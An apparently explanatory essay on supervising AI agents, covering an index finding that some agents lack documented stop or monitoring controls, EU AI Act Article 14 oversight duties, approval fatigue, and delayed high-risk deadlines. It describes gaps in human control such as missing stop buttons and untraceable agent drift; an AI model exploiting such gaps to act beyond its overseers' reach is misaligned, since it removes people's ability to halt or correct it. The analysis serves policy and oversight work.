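Supervisors depend on the controls a product provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four autonomous agents had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. People hesitate to stop one suspect run when doing so also stops everybody else's work.

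Twelve of the 30 agents had no usage monitoring or only warned users when they reached a limit, and two of the five browser agents gave users no way to step in once a task had started. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, so some may have controls that their makers never documented, and some documented controls may not work. Companies may also have added controls since then.

Often no single company can answer for an agent. With Breeze, for example, HubSpot supplies the platform but can't foresee every use, and the customer who configures the agent can't inspect the underlying model.

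The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight along similar lines, but only for high-risk systems. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people assigned to oversight must be able to monitor the system and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

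A control that leaves a database half converted would probably fail that last requirement. But the Article sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against requiring such approval because it creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an obvious interest in avoiding such a rule, but the experiment with dangerous commands supports its argument.

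Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, so the forum post's criticism that it doesn't acknowledge the problem of people trusting accurate systems too much is too harsh. But awareness is a weak remedy, because someone who knows about approval fatigue may still approve the fifty-first prompt without checking it.

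Most coding agents, and probably the agent that renews supplier contracts, fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act covers agents but doesn't make them a separate category, and its high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, the stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore probably qualify. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines consider a system's intended purpose and assess complex agentic systems as a whole. A provider probably couldn't avoid the duty by splitting the screening among forty subagents.

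*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

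The technical standards that should supply the details are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development. Until they are published, each provider has to work out how quickly an agent must stop and what counts as a safe state when eight subagents are halfway through their work.
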